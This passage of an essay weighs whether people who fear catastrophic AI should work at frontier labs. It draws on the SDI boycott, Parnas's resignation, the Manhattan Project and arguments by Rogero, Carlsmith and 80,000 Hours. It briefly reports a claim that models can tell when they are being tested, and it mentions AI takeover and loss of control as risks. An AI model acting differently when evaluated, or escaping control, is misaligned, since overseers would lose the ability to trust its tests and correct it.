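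By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson (1985). Physics Today reported in November that 53 of 73 physicists had signed at Illinois, and a newspaper report of the time, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, put Princeton's count at 42 of 56. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments. That October the organisers claimed nearly 7,000 signatures and nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. These figures come from a newspaper article quoted in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, which also contains a similar pledge by eight people at Berkeley's computer science division.

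Support was much weaker outside physics departments. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories circulated a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. They did not pledge to refuse the work, because they had little control over their funding and some might have had to resign to keep such a pledge. Staff at AI companies who signed the 2026 open letter on pacing AI development also did not promise to refuse work.

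The boycott also went further than most physicists wanted. *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, in Physics Today, describes a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, but they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. That research was the part of the programme that universities were most likely to do, and those who signed the pledge refused money for it too.

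The signatories gave up grants, and junior researchers had the most to lose. One Princeton organiser said that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he was not keen to fund people who vocally rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Researchers also faced pressure to join the boycott. Jack Ruina, who had deep concerns about SDI himself, objected to this pressure in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. Some campaigners at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but backed down.

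SDI survived the boycott. In June 1986 Physics Today observed that the share of physics research paid for by SDI or the Pentagon was growing even as more physicists joined the boycott. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but budget deficits and worries about arms control treaties also put pressure on its funding, so it is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. The government closed the SDI organisation in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The historian Rebecca Slayton writes in *Discursive Choices* that SDI became a greatly expanded research programme that held up arms control negotiations, but never a working weapons system.

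The boycott undermined the claim that scientists were enthusiastic. A rival group formed to defend SDI attracted about 90 scientists. According to Gwynne, a study by the American Physical Society cast doubt on several of the assumptions behind plans for early deployment. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that members of the American Mathematical Society later voted by 57% to give the programme no support. The pledge did not cause those events by itself, but together they made it much harder for officials to dismiss the critics as a fringe.

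### David Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in June 1985 from a panel that advised the SDI organisation on computing. The job paid $1,000 a day. He had long consulted for the US Navy and had no general objection to military research, so officials could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist. He attached eight short essays to his resignation, and *American Scientist* published them that year as "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

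Parnas argued that nobody could ever trust the software. It would have to tell warheads from decoys without its designers knowing in advance what an enemy would launch, and control a network of sensors and weapons, some of which would fail during the battle. Large programs normally become reliable because people use them, find the faults and fix them. The first realistic test of this one would be a nuclear attack, which would be over before any programmer could correct a mistake. He concluded that the United States could not safely give up its missiles in exchange for such a defence, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that it might work and build more missiles to overwhelm it.

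The rest of the panel disagreed. In December 1985 it reported that the software was feasible if designers gave the system a looser, decentralised structure, so that it could keep working when parts failed. Parnas lost the consulting fees but kept his university post, and the programme continued. His resignation still had more effect than most, because it gave opponents in Congress and the press a technical argument they could repeat and SDI's supporters had to answer.

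### How well the comparison with AI holds

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI and at Los Alamos, thinks people who are deeply worried about AI but work on it anyway are in a position like that of the Manhattan Project's scientists. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023), a talk to an audience that included many AI workers, he points them to Rotblat's memoir. He also recalls meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". AI's builders use the same history differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likes to quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, according to a Vox article reposted by Sarkari Forms.

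Rotblat's employer restricted him more than Coxon's did. Rotblat needed the army's permission to leave and had to keep quiet about his reasons. Coxon gave up his unvested equity, but nobody accused him of spying, and he explained his reasons on X and then in an interview with Axios. He can therefore influence other researchers now, which Rotblat could not do in 1944. However, a researcher who leaves one AI company can join another, and so can their replacement.

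Private ownership also changes whom a refuser can appeal to. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in AI companies, points out that in the 1940s everyone assumed governments would decide how to use nuclear weapons. The SDI boycotters could try to influence Congress, which voted on the programme's budget every year. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a boycott by university scientists would put less direct pressure on them.

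Governments do not always listen to scientists either. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists argued in the Franck Report that the United States should not use the bomb on a Japanese city without first demonstrating it, and the government ignored them. Spicker, who writes a personal blog, says physics students usually learn from this that the decision would have been made anyway and that it was better to have principled scientists involved than not. Spicker believed that for a long time and is now less sure. Rotblat's case does not settle the question, because neither his leaving the project nor his colleagues' advice from inside it prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

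Fear of a rival drove the Manhattan Project and is central to the race argument at AI labs. But Rotblat left when the rival turned out not to exist, and AI companies have real competitors whose products they can see. His reasons for leaving therefore don't give an AI researcher grounds to resign today, and his reasoning in 1939 could even justify joining. Coxon left while the race was still on, which makes his refusal closer to Meitner's. Los Alamos does show how easily people carry on after their original reason has gone. Someone who joins a lab because of a rival would do well to decide beforehand what evidence would make them leave, since curiosity and career worries will still be motives to stay when that evidence arrives.

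The biggest difference from AI work is that the bomb had one purpose, so Meitner could refuse to work on it and continue with physics. A large pretraining run produces a model that may help with medicine, programming and weapons, so a researcher who refuses to work on it also gives up a part in the benefits. Rotblat and Wiener feared what governments would do with weapons that worked as intended, so their cases fit best with disputes about AI labs' customers. Practical Apologetics, for example, uses the Manhattan Project to discuss whether Anthropic may limit what the government does with its models. Coxon's main fear, by contrast, is that nobody will be able to control the systems.

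Parnas's argument is therefore probably the closest precedent, even though he and the AI refusers feared opposite outcomes. He objected that engineers could not know whether a system was trustworthy until a failure would be catastrophic. Coxon makes a related point when he says that models can tell when someone is testing them, and David Robinson made another when he left OpenAI and criticised its practice of learning from failures after release. The physicists who signed the pledge mostly thought that Star Wars would not work. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told Physics Today that the idea of a foolproof missile shield offended his colleagues' scientific judgment more than their morals. That made agreement easier. People who refuse to build more powerful AI expect it to work, and they have to persuade colleagues who are watching it succeed that its success is dangerous.

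## Is it wrong to help build AI you think may be catastrophic?

In 2025 Joe Rogero wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, that several promising software engineers had asked whether they should work at a frontier lab. Rogero's answer is "always 'No'". The advice is for people who want AI to go well and mainly concerns work that brings superintelligence closer. Rogero does not object to people earning a living from ordinary useful products.

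### The case against any lab job

Rogero argues that AI labs mainly produce research that makes frontier models more capable, and that this research hastens human extinction because no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. Rogero therefore considers helping with it, "as a very strong default", one of the gravest mistakes a person can make.

Rogero extends the objection to safety-only roles. Even if managers never push a safety researcher into capability work, Rogero argues, most safety work at the labs already "enables or excuses continued scaling" and doesn't address the hard problems. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research and would like to see more of it, but says the labs put far more effort into making models stronger and will use any safety finding that helps them do so.

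Rogero also answers the usual reasons for joining. For someone who hopes to sound the alarm from inside, the problem is that labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. Someone who hopes to steer the lab will find that the most reckless competitor sets the pace. Anyone good enough to get hired can probably do good research elsewhere. People who argue that a less careful engineer would otherwise take the job still have to explain how they would make the lab safer, and Rogero thinks they give up too early on a global halt. Rogero recommends work on policy and technical governance instead.

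Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, had already made a similar case against safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ellen gave four reasons:

- Safety researchers cannot invent general methods of containment as fast as other engineers make the models larger, more complex and more connected to the outside world.
- Safety work helps capability work. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models make them easier to sell, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them.
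- Labs change under competition. Managers can order a safety researcher to do work that the person never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep one's bearings.
- Visible safety teams help a lab recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. Ellen calls this "safety-washing".

The claim about containment, if true, would also count against safety research at a nonprofit, so it supports stopping AI development more than moving safety work out of the labs. The other reasons apply specifically to labs, but how strong they are depends on the person, since a well-known researcher lends a lab more credibility than an unknown one. 80,000 Hours replied under the post that it disagreed, and that a lab job, sometimes even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers.

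Rogero and Ellen argue mainly from consequences, saying that capability work brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to make them safe. People who refuse often mix this with two other arguments. The argument from complicity is that nobody should take part in a wrong, even if it would happen anyway. The argument from general rules is based on what would happen if everyone who shared the worry did the same. The objection that a refuser's replacement will do the work just as well, if correct, defeats the argument from consequences but not the argument from complicity.

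### Whether the work leaves less time for safety

One commenter thought Rogero's argument failed if the labs had even a 20% chance of producing an aligned superintelligence. A motivated person could then join a lab, they said, and raising that chance to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one career. Another commenter doubted the 20% but accepted it for the sake of argument, and supposed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving the problem. On those numbers, a lab job that added 0.01 percentage points to the labs' chances would do net harm if the extra speed lowered the nonprofits' chances by more than 0.0025 points.

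That break-even figure is correct if the two efforts are independent and either one is enough. The lab's success matters only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so a gain of 0.01 points there adds 0.002 points to humanity's overall chance. The nonprofits' success matters only in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, so a loss of 0.0025 points subtracts the same amount. On these numbers, very little acceleration cancels a real contribution to safety. But nobody has measured the nonprofits' 80% chance of success. If it were 20%, the job could lower it by 0.01 points, four times as much, before doing net harm.

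Another objection is that delay can be dangerous. In a passage that Ellen quotes, 80,000 Hours has argued that advanced AI might develop faster if it is developed later, because the world's supply of computing power could keep growing while research stood still. Researchers call this a computing overhang. Suppose research on larger models stopped for two years while the compute available for one training run grew fivefold a year. The first lab to resume could train with 25 times as much compute as before. Its models might skip several stages that would otherwise have given safety researchers time to study them and governments time to react.

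Ellen replied that the growth of compute depends on the labs. They were buying specialised chips faster than Nvidia, the main supplier, could make them, and that demand is why producers expand. If the labs scaled up more slowly, fewer chips would accumulate.

Ellen's reply works well for a broad slowdown in which labs also spend less. It is weaker if a few researchers withhold better algorithms while companies keep buying hardware at the same rate, because whoever finds those algorithms later will have more hardware to run them on. Refusing to help a lab plan bigger data centres would tend to shrink an overhang, while refusing to improve training methods might add to one. The overhang is a serious consideration for people designing a pause, but one person's effect on it would be tiny, so it is a poor reason for an individual to take a capability job.

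Capability jobs also differ greatly in how much they speed up AI progress. An engineer who improves how a chatbot lays out its answers makes the product a little easier to sell, which speeds up progress far less than a method that halves the compute needed for training. 80,000 Hours suggested that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous, and Ellen asked what that claim was based on. Ellen would point out that revenue pays for compute, but that effect is less direct. Someone who cares only about consequences should therefore judge roles one at a time, which is hard to reconcile with "always".

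Even a person in a central role may feel that their share is too small to count. The philosopher Jonathan Glover responded to this feeling in 1975, and Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021) explain his answer. A hundred bandits each take one baked bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers lose their whole lunch. Glover held that each bandit has done a fraction of the total harm, which here equals one lunch. If 5,000 people together bring dangerous AI forward by a year, then by the same reasoning each has taken a little under two hours from the time available for safety research.

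Glover treated harms with a sharp threshold differently. In an election, votes beyond the one that secures a majority change nothing. The loss of research time is like the beans, but the catastrophe is more like the election, since safety researchers either find a solution in time or do not. Losing two hours will almost certainly not change that outcome. An individual's share is best thought of as a very small chance of making an enormous difference, and people disagree about how seriously to take such chances.

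### Taking part in a wrong that would happen anyway

Glover's essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise do it. Glover thought that if an action makes no difference to what happens, it is not wrong. He added that such cases are rarer than people suppose, because actions have side effects that are easy to miss.

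In *Against Utilitarianism*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder. Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best overall results, George should obviously accept. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do, an idea he connects with integrity.

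An AI engineer who hears "better you than someone careless" is in much the same position as George. But George's laboratory exists to develop weapons, while an AI lab hopes to cure diseases and fears that it may lose control of its AI along the way. George is also close to desperate, while most people with an offer from a frontier lab could find other well-paid work, so the AI engineer has less excuse. Williams also dismissed the idea that George should worry about setting a precedent, because nobody was watching him. Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience, so an AI researcher's choice can matter as an example.

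The Oxford philosopher MacAskill (2013) takes the opposite side in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, arguing that people may often take morally controversial jobs for the sake of the good they can do with the salary. His central example is Sophie, who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give much of her pay to charity. The company harms people by adding to climate change. But someone else would take the job if Sophie declined, so she makes nobody worse off unless the company emits more carbon with her than with her replacement. If she reduced emissions, everyone she was supposedly harming would benefit. MacAskill excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.

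Sophie's defence works less well for a capability researcher. Labs hire whoever they expect to do the work best, and a better researcher makes progress faster, so the replacement would probably cause somewhat less of the harm. How much less depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work. A person who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% might also reasonably wonder whether building the technology still counts as merely controversial work.

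80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, is more cautious about harmful work in general. Its guide *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against any career that directly causes serious harm, even for the greater good, because people tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they stand to gain money or status, and a harmful workplace can wear down a person's character. The guide adds that even convinced consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, should allow for being wrong, since only 23.6% of 931 professional philosophers in a survey it cites accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

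The guide makes exceptions for cases like Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jewish workers. According to the guide, a job's benefits may outweigh the moral objections when they exceed its harms by a factor of about 100. Below that, it matters whether the harm is a means to the good or only a side effect, whether the people affected consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

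Suppose an engineer believes that taking a lab job will add one in a million to the chance of catastrophe by speeding up progress, and remove three in a million by making the lab more careful. The benefit is three times the harm, and 80,000 Hours thinks two to five times can be enough when the harm is a side effect, as it is here. But the people at risk include everyone alive, and the same guide treats their lack of consent as a reason to decline when the benefit is less than a hundred times the harm. MacAskill could answer that the job has no victims because it lowers the risk for each of those people. The answers differ because the guide's consent test counts the added risk separately, while MacAskill's argument counts only the total change in risk.

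The argument from complicity also applies only to people who think they are taking part in something wrong, and many AI researchers do not. Prominent estimates of the risk run from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's view that it is effectively zero. The median estimate in the 2022 survey that Nolan cites was 5%, so about half of the researchers gave that figure or less. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most, the same share in universities and in industry. A larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems.

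The 3% is easy to misread, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate. A survey of the whole field also doesn't show what people at frontier labs think. Coxon, quoted in TechSpot (2026), said they "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", although he thought this less true of OpenAI. Colleagues who think the risk is negligible may be mistaken, and their work may be just as dangerous, but they are not knowingly doing wrong. Accusing them of complicity will probably not persuade them.

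Some appeals to lab staff ignore this. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges them to resign at once, telling them that they are smart enough to see through the wishful thinking and that their consciences will not forgive them. A commenter replied that such appeals assume the right choice is obvious and the listener is self-deceived, and that both assumptions are often false.

### If everyone who shared the worry refused

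A joint refusal could change a great deal, even if one resignation changes little. Ellen asked what would happen if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and said publicly that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain on safety. That would show a whole community that it might have to restrict the work. Ellen would rather have less talented and less trustworthy-looking people join the labs. *Do you work at an AI lab?* led to a proposal that worried staff should strike or form a union, and demand that labs move people from capability research to alignment.

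The obvious objection to a rule of refusal is that it would leave the labs to people who are not worried. One commenter on that post put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50% and still advised staff to stay. The commenter argued that their replacements would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger, and that many worried staff could one day press for a pause together. Similar reasoning also supports a rule that everyone who shares the worry should join, which would make the labs more careful but also more capable, more respectable and harder to criticise from outside.

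Glover distrusted the question "what if everyone did it?" because the answer depends on how one describes the act. "Telling a lie" and "telling a lie to prevent a murder" lead to very different answers. An engineer can usually find a description that permits what they already wanted to do. It would probably be bad if everyone who feared AI sped it up, but it might be good if everyone who feared AI took a safety job and left once the lab broke its promises.

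Pomona College also describes Glover's idea of a spiral, which can support part of the argument. When a political party loses voters, it looks hopeless and loses more, so a single vote can matter more than it seems to. Refusals might spread in the same way. If everyone who signed the open letter on pacing AI stopped capability work in the same week, no lab could easily replace them, but each signatory has reason to wait for the rest. According to AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, waiting is comfortable partly because the benefits arrive now, the disaster may be decades away, and people commonly care less about future strangers than about themselves today.

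### Carlsmith's argument for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts most of the premises behind refusal. He thinks AI has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the disaster, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else would build it anyway.

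Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, because it can set good industry standards, share alignment research and publish evidence of danger. When he imagines the industry without it, he feels worse. He admits that this comparison may mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world. He is also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when doing so would be commercially crippling.

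He then argues that whether Anthropic is net harmful is "not a decisive crux" for him, because what matters is whether his own work there would do good. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

In a footnote, he says his first guess is that a new employee strengthens "whatever vector that institution represents", so someone who joins an institution that pushes the world in a bad direction probably helps it do so. But he adds that a particular person's work can have the opposite effect, and that one has to check each case while allowing for bias and for long-standing rules of thumb against such exceptions.

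Carlsmith acknowledges that good results may not be enough to justify joining a lab. Deontological moral views forbid certain acts even when they would produce more good. He also considers decision theories on which a person should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons alike. A researcher who finds a reason to join might expect thousands of similar people to find the same reason, and on these theories should judge the combined effect of them all joining. On another version, a person should follow the policy they would have chosen before knowing their own position. Carlsmith does not work through these theories for lab jobs, but he reports a "reasonably strong intuition" that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies pass both the moral and the decision-theoretic test. He concludes that, if this intuition is reliable, the fact that an institution is net harmful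 does not by itself show that nobody should work there.

Another footnote applies the same theories to the companies. If the race were a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all stopped but each gains by continuing, then a company might have to stop because it wants the others to stop. Carlsmith thinks this argument fails because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does. Their choices do not mirror Anthropic's, so Anthropic cannot affect them by choosing well. Similarly, a researcher who refuses as a policy can hope that others who share the worry will do the same, but cannot hope this of colleagues who think the worry is nonsense.

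Carlsmith's argument is weakest when extended from safety staff to everyone else at a lab. The colleagues he names, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, work on safety, and so does he in a broad sense. A safety researcher can plausibly work against the direction of a harmful lab. This is much harder to believe of an engineer whose job is to make the next model stronger, since that work moves the lab further in that direction. Carlsmith's argument therefore defends safety-only roles against Rogero and Ellen better than it defends capability work. Defending capability work requires a separate argument that the role gives enough influence to outweigh the acceleration.

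Some readers were unconvinced. One wrote that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of opposing the company, for instance by working for an international treaty. Another answered that he judged the objections and replies differently. Carlsmith does discuss campaigning to restrain AI development, and he supports it. But he doesn't think safety-minded people should work only on that, because many kinds of pause help only by allowing time for safety research that somebody then has to do.

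### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of the argument between Rogero and the critics would end if they agreed on the facts. The commenters who traded 20% for 80% both wanted the best odds for humanity, but they disagreed about whether labs or nonprofits are more likely to solve alignment. One expected the solution to look like ordinary machine learning research on large models, which would favour the labs. The other thought the labs' leaders were not seriously trying. Ellen and 80,000 Hours likewise disagree about what safety teams achieve. Evidence could in principle settle these questions, though perhaps not before people have to choose jobs.

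George and his older colleague agree on every fact but still disagree about what George should do. Someone who feels as George does can decline the work even while accepting that the lab will build the same model on the same day without them. How replaceable they are has no bearing on that choice. But this reason for declining cannot justify pressing others to quit on the grounds that quitting will slow AI down.

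People also disagree about whose lives count. Some care mainly about people now alive, most of whom will die of old age if advanced AI and the medicine it might bring take 50 years to arrive. They may accept a considerable risk of extinction to get advanced AI sooner, while someone who also counts future generations would not. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters less than it seems, because even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for a better understanding of safety. This argument depends on how quickly safety research can advance, which Rogero's critics could dispute without disagreeing about values.

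## Can taking a capability role reduce the risk?

Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic don't settle whether a job making its models more capable can also reduce the risk. People who take capability jobs despite fearing catastrophe usually give one of four reasons: to help the most careful lab stay ahead, to influence the company from inside, to learn skills for later safety work, or to be in a position to raise an alarm.

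### Keeping the most careful lab in front

The race argument starts from the belief that somebody will soon build extremely powerful AI no matter what any one person does. Developers differ in how careful they are, and the first to succeed may gain a lead that nobody can close, so it would be safer for a careful lab to build it first. That lab also needs strong models in the meantime, because its safety researchers experiment on them and because a company that has fallen behind has less influence on rivals and governments. If all this is right, an engineer who improves the careful lab's models reduces the risk even though powerful AI arrives a little sooner.

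Nick Joseph, then Anthropic's head of training, defended this position in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He asked what would happen if Anthropic dissolved and its staff went to work for its competitors. He guessed that those competitors would not slow down or become more careful, and said that if he expected them to, Anthropic would probably be doing something wrong. Someone deciding whether to join could ask more narrowly whether the world would be on a better path if Anthropic had better models.

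Before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, Joseph's team had nobody free for a critical research project, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, for help. Perez and most of his team worked on it for two weeks. Joseph concluded that the safety staff also thought it critical to stay at the frontier, which reassured him that he was "maybe not doing evil". Perez's view is some evidence, since he knows the risks well, but people who doubt the race argument are less likely to work at Anthropic. The episode also partly supports Remmelt Ellen's warning that labs move safety researchers onto capability work, although Joseph requested the help rather than ordering it.

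The interviewer raised a common objection with Joseph, asking why anyone should train Claude 4 when researchers still had so much to learn from Claude 3. Joseph agreed that there was plenty left to do, but expected safety research to become better targeted as models got closer to AGI. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the strongest models, but a weaker reason to build those models sooner, because the research would be just as well targeted if they arrived two years later and could draw on two more years of earlier work.

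Racing can also make a careful lab less careful. 80,000 Hours expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike, because even their social missions depend on keeping up, and Jacob Coxon told Axios that a lab under pressure to race has to cut corners. The argument also leads people to start competing labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be more responsible, and Ilya Sutskever later did something similar. Joseph accepted that Anthropic added some pressure on its rivals but thought it was small compared with what they already faced. His view was easier to believe in 2024 than in late 2026, when Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace.

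The best recent evidence that it matters which lab leads comes from a dispute over military use. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind over it, described the dispute in Transformer, a publication about AI. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use", with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which damaged its business with other companies. OpenAI made a deal and said it had kept the same restrictions, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract. Google signed as well. The labs behaved differently under the same pressure, as people who make the race argument assume, but Anthropic's refusal did not stop the other two from signing.

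Anthropic's own safety rules are less encouraging. In 2023 it published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing models with dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. Version 3.0, released in 2026, moved away from hard commitments. Earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. Competition was therefore a reason both to build a careful lab and to loosen its restraints. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Supporters of the race argument hope for this kind of restraint, though six weeks is short.

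Whether a capability role reduces the risk depends heavily on what rival labs want. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin in an interview that AI companies are not trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also rejects that comparison. But signers of the 2026 open letter, including research chiefs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asked for tools to slow down together. If they speak for their companies, an agreement is possible, and a worried engineer would do more good by helping to bring it about than by improving the careful lab's next model.

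### Influence from inside

A worried employee may be able to push a company towards caution in ways that an outsider cannot. One anonymous expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours called employees part of an organisation's "conscience" and advised spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. That advice is probably sound, but it means that a capability researcher gains influence by making AI more powerful. Another expert recommended taking capability jobs for influence only to people in very senior roles who would lobby for work on the risks. 80,000 Hours treats influence over a lab's culture as a bonus and advises against making it a main reason to join.

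Joseph said in 2024 that there was no work at Anthropic he would refuse to contribute to. If he thought a project was bad for the world, he would write a document arguing against it and send it to whoever was responsible, because "just opting out isn't going to actually change it". Turner tried something similar at Google. Expecting the company to give way to the Pentagon, he drafted a proposal and spent months seeking support for it. He wrote on his blog, turntrout, that those responsible let it "wilt unattended" until Google signed, and he resigned. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, not extinction, and one failure does not prove that insiders are powerless. But Turner had sympathetic colleagues and a public pledge to cite, advantages many employees would lack.

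80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence that may disappear soon, in *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page for people considering action on AI. It reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won meaningful clarifications and commitments. Its other two OpenAI examples, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, became more influential after they left. Neither had a capability job at OpenAI, where Leung led governance work and Kokotajlo researched policy.

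### Skills for later safety work

A junior engineer at a frontier lab learns how the strongest models work and adds little to them at first. One expert in the survey thought this early-career learning probably does more good than the capability work does harm, even on a fairly pessimistic view of that work. The engineer can then take the skills to a safety team or a nonprofit.

Joseph is "pretty sceptical" of spending years preparing in a field that grows this fast. He said that probably only tens of people worked on large language models in 2021, compared with thousands by 2024, so he had more potential for impact when he knew less. The field is also young enough that a newcomer can contribute quickly. And if AGI is five years away, spending two of them learning uses up a large part of the time. This objection is stronger now that many researchers expect shorter timelines.

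The plan also relies on the person leaving. The expert who favoured junior jobs warned of a comfortable career with regular promotions in which someone never gets round to the most important safety work. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out taking a slightly harmful job to do good later, but is wary because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts. It recommends looking hard for another way to build the skills.

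### Being placed to raise an alarm

Someone who trains frontier models may see a danger before the public does, and people may believe a warning from someone who did the work. Joe Rogero objected that labs keep their most sensitive information for senior staff and that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. Coxon's resignation partly counters the first objection, because he was not senior and revealed no secret test result, yet his post reached an enormous audience. But he had done three years of pretraining work by then, and anyone who copies him would make a similar contribution to capabilities before giving a warning. Kokotajlo and David Robinson gave prominent warnings after governance and safety jobs, so people can be heard without taking a capability role.

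### What 80,000 Hours and its experts advise

80,000 Hours asked people it had chosen, with a known range of views, whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. It received 11 answers and used them in writing its 2023 review of lab jobs. By a rough count, three respondents were firmly against such roles, three were broadly open to them, and five said it depended on the job or the person.

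One opponent compared AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of profit. Another wrote that while alignment lags behind, the main effect of capability work is to "hasten the destruction of everything". The third rejected the race argument, calling people who speed up "friendly" developers "extremely irresponsible". This expert thought that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both gains time and uses it for safety work.

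On the other side, one expert thought that a single engineer usually has a small effect on capabilities, which the benefits can easily outweigh. Another estimated that one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. But that figure counts everyone in machine learning. If 50 people were working on large language models that year, in line with Joseph's "tens", one more would have been an increase of 2%, which is 120 times as much.

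The third expert who was open to capability roles thought the risk depends mostly on whether the first two to five labs to build transformative AI trust each other enough to agree on rules and enforce them. In this expert's view, a capability job at a large lab is worth taking if the person can, without deception, make one lab think another is 1% less likely to betray it. A 0.1% reduction might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. Nobody could measure such changes, but the standard is still hard to meet because most engineers have no dealings with rival labs. The expert advised anyone who could not judge their own effect on this trust to stay out of capability research.

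Several experts with views in between thought people should consider the specific work. One advised against working on the main obstacles to AGI, for example by making large models more efficient to train, unless the work clearly helped alignment or the researcher carefully limited the harm. The same expert told students not to worry, since most student projects don't matter much.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work when one of its primary effects is to speed up transformative AI. It applies this beyond research, to roles in sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations at frontier companies. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leadership and structures enough "to feel awesome about them being a force for good".

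80,000 Hours published the review in June 2023 and updated it substantially in August 2024, explaining that events in between had made it more concerned about working for these companies. The revised review describes OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman and the resignations of safety staff who reportedly never received the computing power that the company had promised them. By September 2026 the review had received only light edits, and its advice was the same. Its comparison of the companies is therefore old, and anyone relying on the exception for trusted companies would need to check the more recent record.

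### Pace and Chan's four exceptions

In *Debate*, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, and Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, spent about an hour and three quarters looking for the strongest arguments about when it might be ethical to work at a capability company. They drew their sides at random, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Both assumed that the companies risk human extinction or a permanent AI takeover. Pace, who had to defend working there, proposed four exceptions to a general rule against it, and Chan answered each of them.

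- **A concrete way to prevent the disaster.** Pace's example was the engineers who made the atomic bomb safer to handle. If the mechanism is clear, he thought even a 10% chance of success would be enough. Chan replied that few if any people who join a lab have such a mechanism in mind, and that most join largely for money or status.
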